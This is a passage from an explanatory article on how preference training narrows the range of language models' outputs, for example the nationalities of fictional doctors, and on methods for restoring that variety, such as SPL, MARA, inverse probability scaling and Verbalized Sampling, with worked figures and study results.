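The answers could also sound like an outsider's guess. Wang and colleagues asked some people to imitate groups they didn't belong to. When models were asked what life in America is like for people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to these imitations than to members' own accounts in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border when it discussed immigration. Answers about White people were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from others.

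Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the flattening. The better one is that text rarely identifies its author's group, so a model that reads "blind" mostly learns what people write about blind people. The other is that log loss rewards the likelier answer, which seems wrong as stated, because log loss is lowest when a model reproduces the whole distribution. Tuning may add to the problem. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) reports that distortions of autistic people's communication grew with the intensity of alignment training.

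### Covering, following and matching

People disagree about the right spread partly because they have different ideas of what a model should do with differences between people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims: covering all the reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopting a perspective on request (steerable pluralism) and matching how often a chosen population gives each answer (distributional pluralism).

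They don't rank these, because each suits different uses. Advice on a contested question should cover a range of views, without presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. A writing assistant should follow its user's perspective. Matching a population's spread of answers matters most when a model stands in for that population, as in a trial run of a survey.

Matching is the hardest of the three to justify for a general assistant. A model that matches a population repeats that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose distribution a model such as ChatGPT should match, and note that for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each response. For example, statistics on doctors' nationalities exist, but they don't show how often the doctor in a good short story should be Norwegian.

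### Assume, ask, list or vary?

When a request doesn't specify a group, a model can assume one and say so, ask the user, list answers for several groups, or vary its choice from one answer to the next. Suppose 100 people ask for the emergency number. Of these, 55 live in country A, 20 in B, 15 in C and 10 in D, and each country has a different number.

| Response | People who get their own number | Cost |
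|---|---|---|
| Assume A | 55 | 45 people get a wrong number, which they may notice if the answer names the country |
| Ask | 100 | everyone has to answer a question first |
| List all four | 100 | everyone has to find the right line |
| Vary in proportion | 37.5 on average | 62.5 people get a wrong number, and a repeated question may get a different answer |

Varying the answer does worst here, as it did under right-or-wrong grading, because each person needs one particular fact. In an emergency, a short labelled list is probably best, because asking a question takes time. For income tax, listing the rules of twenty countries would make the relevant ones hard to find. Lists also have biases, such as the American answers that models add in other languages.

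Whether to assume or ask depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption is right, $v$ the value of a right answer, $L$ the harm from a wrong one and $c$ the cost of answering a question. Asking is better if

$$c < (1-p)(v+L)$$

With $p$ at 55 per cent, $v$ at 1 and wrong answers doing no harm, a question is worth asking if the trouble it causes is less than 0.45. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit rises to 4.5. With $p$ at 97 per cent, the two limits are 0.03 and 0.3.

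If the model states its assumption, a user who notices a mistake can correct it. If everyone notices, assuming is less trouble than asking as long as a correction takes less effort than $c/(1-p)$, which is about twice the effort of a question when $p$ is 55 per cent and 33 times when it is 97 per cent. The four words "Under American federal rules" would have warned the Canadians who received American tax advice. Such a statement helps only people who read it and know that their own rules differ.

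A good average can also hide poor results for a minority. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a user with several yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about some and guesses the rest. A correct guess scores one point, and a preference it asks about scores none, because the burden of the question cancels out the benefit of the answer. Suppose 90 per cent of users want "yes" for every preference and 10 per cent want "no" for every one. With three preferences, guessing "yes" scores 2.7 on average, while asking one question and inferring the other two scores 2. The best policy is then never to ask, and the minority gets nothing it wants. With thirty preferences, guessing scores 27 and asking once scores 29, so asking is better. Similarly, asking which country the user lives in is more worthwhile at the start of a long conversation about moving house, because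 the answer settles the currency, the taxes and the school system.

They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a smaller penalty for each question. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. When the calculation gave much more weight to badly served people, the best number rose to ten, one for each kind.

Asking clarifying questions can also make people check the answers less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. People who were asked questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the part of the decision that the questions had covered. An assistant that asks which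 country the user means and then gives another country's rules may therefore mislead people more than one that never asked.

In practice, models ask clarifying questions too rarely for this to be the usual problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but overwhelmingly answer it directly in ordinary use. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents. People are also selective about what they ask. In the building task studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), they mostly asked about what the task required, such as which way a row of blocks should face, rather than about ambiguous wording.

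The argument for varying the output depends on requests that have many good answers. Park and colleagues prove that, in their model, a fixed response can serve users at least as well as a random one, because the average result of a random mixture can't exceed that of its best member. The proof considers only how well each output fits the person who receives it, so it leaves out any value in the variety of the whole set or in giving country D's users one chance in ten instead of none.

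That last omission is decisive in fiction. A reader who would be happy with a doctor of any nationality gains nothing from a fixed choice, and across a million readers that choice produces a million similar doctors. Asking the reader to pick a nationality would mostly be a nuisance, and offering a list would make no sense. Varying the nationality has almost no downside for the individual reader, provided the story's setting allows it. Variation works even better for a teacher who asks for thirty maths problems, each about a different child, because the teacher can see all thirty names at once and ask for a different mix.

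## Which methods bring variety back, and at what cost?

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make a collapsed model vary its doctors' nationalities. It works poorly because temperature affects every token in a story, while only one or two tokens determine the doctor's nationality.

Raising the temperature can garble most stories while adding only a little variety. Suppose a model is about to write a doctor's surname, and the probability is 97 per cent for nationality A and 1 per cent for each of three others. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 lowers A to 90 per cent. Suppose also that only one token fits at each of the other positions, and that 100,000 wrong tokens share 0.01 per cent of the probability. A higher temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, so the wrong tokens' combined share rises to 3.6 per cent. In a story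 of 80 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong token rises from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

When Slocum and colleagues set the temperature of their DPO-trained model to 1.4, the names and family relationships in its two-sentence doctor stories varied more, but many stories contained strings that aren't words. One example in the paper is again about Dr Amelia, this time with a sibling, and the text breaks down into fragments of computer code. Above 1.5, the model's answers were nearly always nonsense.

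Filters such as min-p sampling can remove the worst tokens. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's, and with it the same model could run at temperatures of up to 4. But a filter based only on probabilities can remove rare nationalities along with typing errors. With the fraction set at a tenth, as in these tests, min-p would also discard B, C and D in the surname example until the temperature reached about 2.

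### Giving entropy its own weight

The other option is to change the training. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln \rho_i$$

where α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying close to the reference model. Ordinary preference training is the case where the two are equal. The best shares follow from the same argument as before:

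$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, \rho_i^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r_i/\alpha}$$

These are the shares from ordinary training raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

At a ratio of 2, one printed story is about Dr Alanna and her mother, and the other is about Dr Emma Hughes and her younger sister. Both are readable, although an estranged brother appears in the second and makes it confusing. All six doctors in the paper's printed examples are women, whatever the method, so the examples show variety in names and relatives better than variety in gender.

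The formula doesn't fully explain why text from a model trained with SPL stays readable, because if the tokens in a text were independent, a temperature on whole answers would have the same effect as a temperature on each token. The text probably stays readable because SPL, like DPO, trains the model on pairs of real answers. This brings the probabilities of two sensible answers closer together, and nothing in the data makes gibberish more likely.

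Increasing variety still worsens performance, most clearly in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of school maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

| Method | Easy problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34 | 49 |
| DPO at a temperature of 1.1 | 26 | 54 |
| SPL at a ratio of 1.1 | 24 | 58 |

The extra variety helps someone who can check 128 attempts and keep a correct one, but someone who asks only once gets a worse answer on average. At these mild settings, SPL did slightly worse than plain temperature on a single attempt at an easy problem, and its advantage grew as the settings became stronger. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually declines under SPL too, but that its answers never became mostly nonsensical, even at a ratio of 11.

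### Extra reward for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. They start from the crossover point, at which two answers are equally likely after ordinary training:

$$r_i - r_j = \beta \ln \frac{\rho_j}{\rho_i}$$

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes this true for all answers that count as good. It takes one good answer that the reference model gives often as an anchor, then raises the reward of each rarer good answer as the formula requires. Suppose A stories score 0.81, the others score 0.80, and β is 0.001. With A as the anchor, D's reward has to rise to 0.81 + 0.001 × ln(0.55/0.10), or about 0.8117. That increase of about 0.012 takes D from one story in about 120,000 to one in four.

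This makes every good answer equally likely, but not necessarily every group. If group A has eleven possible surnames and groups B, C and D have one each, making all fourteen surnames equally likely still puts 79 per cent of the doctors in group A. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

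Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome currently occurs, to stop training from favouring outcomes that are already common. If D stories are a tenth as common as A stories, each D story gets ten times the reward, so the two groups get the same total reward. Without a KL penalty, training has a resting point where each group's share is proportional to its unscaled reward. If that reward is 0.81 for A and 0.80 for each of the other groups, the resting point is 25.2 per cent for A and 24.9 per cent for each of the others, whatever the starting shares.

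In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the scaled version found all four. Scaling cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

To apply this method to stories, somebody would first have to define the outcome as the doctor's nationality and label each story. The method estimates how common an outcome is by counting it within a batch of attempts, and no two stories are identical, so without labels every story would look equally rare. The batch also has to contain a D story before training can reward one. A batch of 16 stories contains at least one 81 per cent of the time when D's share is 10 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the time when that share has fallen to 1 per cent. This kind of correction is therefore much easier to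 make before the model has lost its variety.

Training a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward also preserves mediocre ones. A story that scores half as much as a good one appears half as often, whereas ordinary training would nearly eliminate it.

### Fixing the shares in advance

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the shares. Their method first sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and then maximises the usual penalised reward while keeping the model's answers close to that target. If the match is exact, the probability of an answer $y$ from group $g$ becomes

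$$\pi(y) = t_g \, \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(g)}$$

where $t_g$ is the group's target share, $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability that ordinary training would give the answer, and $\pi^*(g)$ is the group's total under ordinary training. The shares change, but within each group the answers keep the proportions that ordinary training would give them. The best D stories are still the most common D stories.

A judge model classifies each answer by the perspective it expresses, and reinforcement learning uses those classifications to adjust the model being trained. Dierking and colleagues call this stance-distribution matching. In their experiments, it raised the reward on one cultural value and moved the default on another closer to its target.

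The next table compares the methods on one idealised case. The reference shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, A stories score 0.81 and all others 0.80, and β is 0.001. Each group counts as a single answer. The target for stance-distribution matching is the invented nationality mix of the requesters in the five-country example.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 99.996 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
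| SPL, ratio of 2 | 99.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SPL, ratio of 9 | 54 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| MARA | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 25.2 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Stance-distribution matching | 25 | 20 | 45 | 10 |

SPL can lower A's share to about 55 per cent, but at that ratio B, C and D are almost equal, so no ratio restores the original shares. The right ratio also depends on the size of the reward gap. If raters were indifferent to nationality, a ratio of 2 would flatten the shares to 39, 24, 20 and 17 per cent, while in the table the same ratio leaves A at 99 per cent. A developer has to choose one ratio for nationality, gender, plot and everything else.

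Only stance-distribution matching can target an arbitrary mix of groups. It lowers the average reward only slightly here, from 0.81 to 0.8025. But the judge has to identify the groups reliably, because errors such as classifying Dr Lindqvist as Norwegian will steer the model towards the wrong shares.

### Choosing the subject before writing

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trace much of the loss to an earlier stage, SFT, whose example answers cover a narrow range of subjects. They also find that the loss grows with model size. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the tuned versions the larger models were usually less varied. Larger models fit their SFT examples more closely,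 so they also reproduce more of the examples' narrowness. In the researchers' own training runs, adding more SFT examples reduced diversity further.

Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how it is written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ is a short note on the answer's content. The aim is to learn $Q$ (the way of writing) from SFT while keeping the base model's $R$ (the choice of content).

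One method puts a note in front of each document during pre-training. For a passage from a novel, the note gives the topic (family relationships), the field (literature), the main action (a departure) and the characters' names. In supervised fine-tuning, the note goes between the request and the answer, but the model isn't trained to predict it. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a note and then a story that matches it.

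This fits how a single early word can determine a character's nationality. If the note names the doctor, the model chooses the nationality there, where SFT examples never taught it to narrow its choices. The protection is incomplete because the notes and the answers come from the same weights, so training on one can affect the other.

In Springer and colleagues' tests on the stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 per cent of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Diversity was also higher on three other sets of open-ended requests, and the trade-off between diversity and quality was better than with ordinary SFT.

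The main drawback is that a developer can't add the notes to a finished model without further pre-training on annotated text. The method also aims to restore the base model's own spread of subjects, which in the running example would be 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent at best.

### Asking for several answers at once

People who can't retrain a model can still change the request. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, also offer a remedy called Verbalized Sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The user can read all five, or software can draw one of them.

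In their explanation, the model collapses to the most typical answer, which depends on what the request asks for. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for five gets a list, and a list that repeated one joke five times would be very untypical. If the request also asks for probabilities, they argue, the most typical answer is a distribution close to the one the model learned in pre-training. This fits the finding that GPT-4o describes a distribution far better than it draws from one.

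But the model may then repeat the same set of answers instead of the same single answer. If it gives everyone the same five jokes, a million users see only five jokes in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. For each of 100 poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 answers, one or five at a time. The automatic score is the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage. For the human score, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

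| Task and score | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The advertised gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the last column with the first on the automatic score. On that score, a plain list accounts for 59 to 89 per cent of the gain. The human ratings show a similar pattern for jokes, but for stories nearly all of the gain came from adding the probabilities. These ratings covered only ten topics per task.

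The simplest version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking the model to think step by step first, or spreading the request over several turns, removed most of that loss and raised diversity further.

An outside test supports the basic result. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried Verbalized Sampling on two small open models and two sets of long stories. Compared with ordinary answers, the stories were 1.4 to 1.9 times as diverse, and judge models rated them 1 to 7 points higher out of 100.

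Their own method, PRISM, trains a model on several different good answers to each request while adding random noise to its internal representation of the prompt's special tokens. The model learns to use the noise to pick among the answers, so new noise produces a different story. Its stories were about as diverse as those from Verbalized Sampling and scored 6 to 9 points higher on quality, but training required 10,000 prompts with answers from several teacher models.

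### Do the probabilities add anything?

The strongest criticism of Verbalized Sampling comes from *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026), which compared it with asking the model for all the answers it could think of. The paper's score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the maximum possible total for that number of answers. The table shows this score as a percentage after 50 answers.

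| Questions and model | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Fixed list, GPT-4o | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0 | 8.7 |

On fixed-list questions, which have a known set of answers, such as the countries of North America, asking for probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. Liu and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original wording, as a system prompt. In that version, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score on fixed lists from 72 to 79 per cent and made little difference to GPT-4o's.

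These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to. One team asked for five answers and measured how much they differed, while the other asked for as many as possible and counted the good ones. Even on the first team's automatic scores, including probabilities improved on a plain list by only 6 to 20 per cent. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the earlier answers in the model's context while it writes the next one.

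Long lists also have drawbacks. On requests from real users, the average model gave 14 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time and 28 when asked for all 50 at once. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. On another set of questions, the listed answers were about a third as long. The shorter length matters little for a list of names, but a user who wants one good story would get several shorter ones instead.

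Newer models still have this problem. When asked for all possible answers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave between 24 and 27 distinct answers out of 50. Different models did best on different requests, so Liu and colleagues trained a small program to choose one of 18 open models for each request. Coverage rose from 23.8 per cent with the best single model to 26.3 per cent, but the method took two to three times as long to run.

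### Whose probabilities are they?

If the probabilities a model states matched a real population, software could draw from them and get the right mix. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to name a US state, gives California a probability of 0.25, Alaska 0.17, Maine 0.15, Vermont 0.12 and South Dakota 0.11.

This distribution is more varied than California every time, but it is hard to say what it represents. California has more than 50 times as many people as Alaska, but here it is only 1.5 times as likely. If all states were equally likely, each would have 2 per cent, yet sampling from this distribution would give one of these five states four times out of five.

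*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* compares the stated probabilities for states, countries and programming languages with how often each name occurs in a body of text. Agreement would mean that the method recovers the shares in the training text, not those in a population.

In simulated conversations where one person asks another to donate to charity, Verbalized Sampling brought the donations closer to those in real conversations than direct prompting did. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations. However, one of the two best set-ups picked at random from the candidate replies instead of using their stated probabilities, so the variety among the candidates may have mattered more than the probabilities.

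The numbers are more meaningful when the request names the population. *BehaviorBench* (2026) asked models to describe the distribution of people's answers on nine behavioural tasks. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data this way than through repeated sampling. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to come closer through sampling. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling and last at describing.

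Huang and Diggans found that a Llama model gave degenerate distributions when asked for one travel destination at a time, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1, but a varied one when asked for the whole distribution. They used the distribution the model stated as the baseline, so the comparison can't show which method came closer to where people fly.

### What would work for a missing nationality?

The methods differ most in whether they follow the shares a developer intends.

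| Method | Does variety rise? | Does it follow intended shares? | Does quality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Yes | No | No, it falls quickly |
| SPL | Yes | Only by careful tuning | Better than with temperature |
| MARA | Yes | Equal shares for good answers | Yes, in its authors' tests |
| Inverse probability scaling | Yes | Shares proportional to reward | Yes, in its authors' tests |
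| Stance-distribution matching | As far as the target asks | Moves closer to them | Reward rose on a separate value |
| Annotations | Yes | Aims at the pre-training shares | Better trade-off than SFT |
| Verbalized Sampling | Yes | Not shown | Mixed |
| Asking for all answers | Yes | No | Falls down the list |

Few of the tests involve the categories that users leave open, and none of the main experiments dealt with dialect. Those experiments tested inverse probability scaling on grids, puzzles with several valid hypotheses, and molecules; MARA on language tasks and molecules; and PRISM on stories, maths and code.

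The test of SPL comes closest to the doctor example, since Slocum and colleagues counted the names and genders of the doctors in 100 stories per method. They also measured the spread of opinion on 60 political statements. Springer and colleagues had a judge model label each story's main character, location and cultural context, but their score averages these with five other features, such as genre and imagery, so a model could improve its score by varying the imagery while giving every hero the same nationality. Stance-distribution matching has been tried on cultural values, which are closer to a persona than to a nationality. In the charity conversations, each simulated person came with a description, so the model didn't have to invent one.

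For a category with a known list of members, software can also pick one at random. For nationality, it picks according to the chosen shares, giving D a 10 per cent chance, and adds the result to the request before passing it to the model. The shares then come out right on average without retraining, as long as the model follows the instruction. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes two looser versions of this idea. One puts a random string into the prompt as a source of variety, and the other trains a model to give a different kind of answer for each of several special tokens.

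Naming the nationality can still leave the plots much the same, as in the stories for 236 countries. It also varies only the attributes that someone thought to list. If a developer draws the doctor's nationality at random from four countries, the doctor may still be looking after an ailing father in every story.
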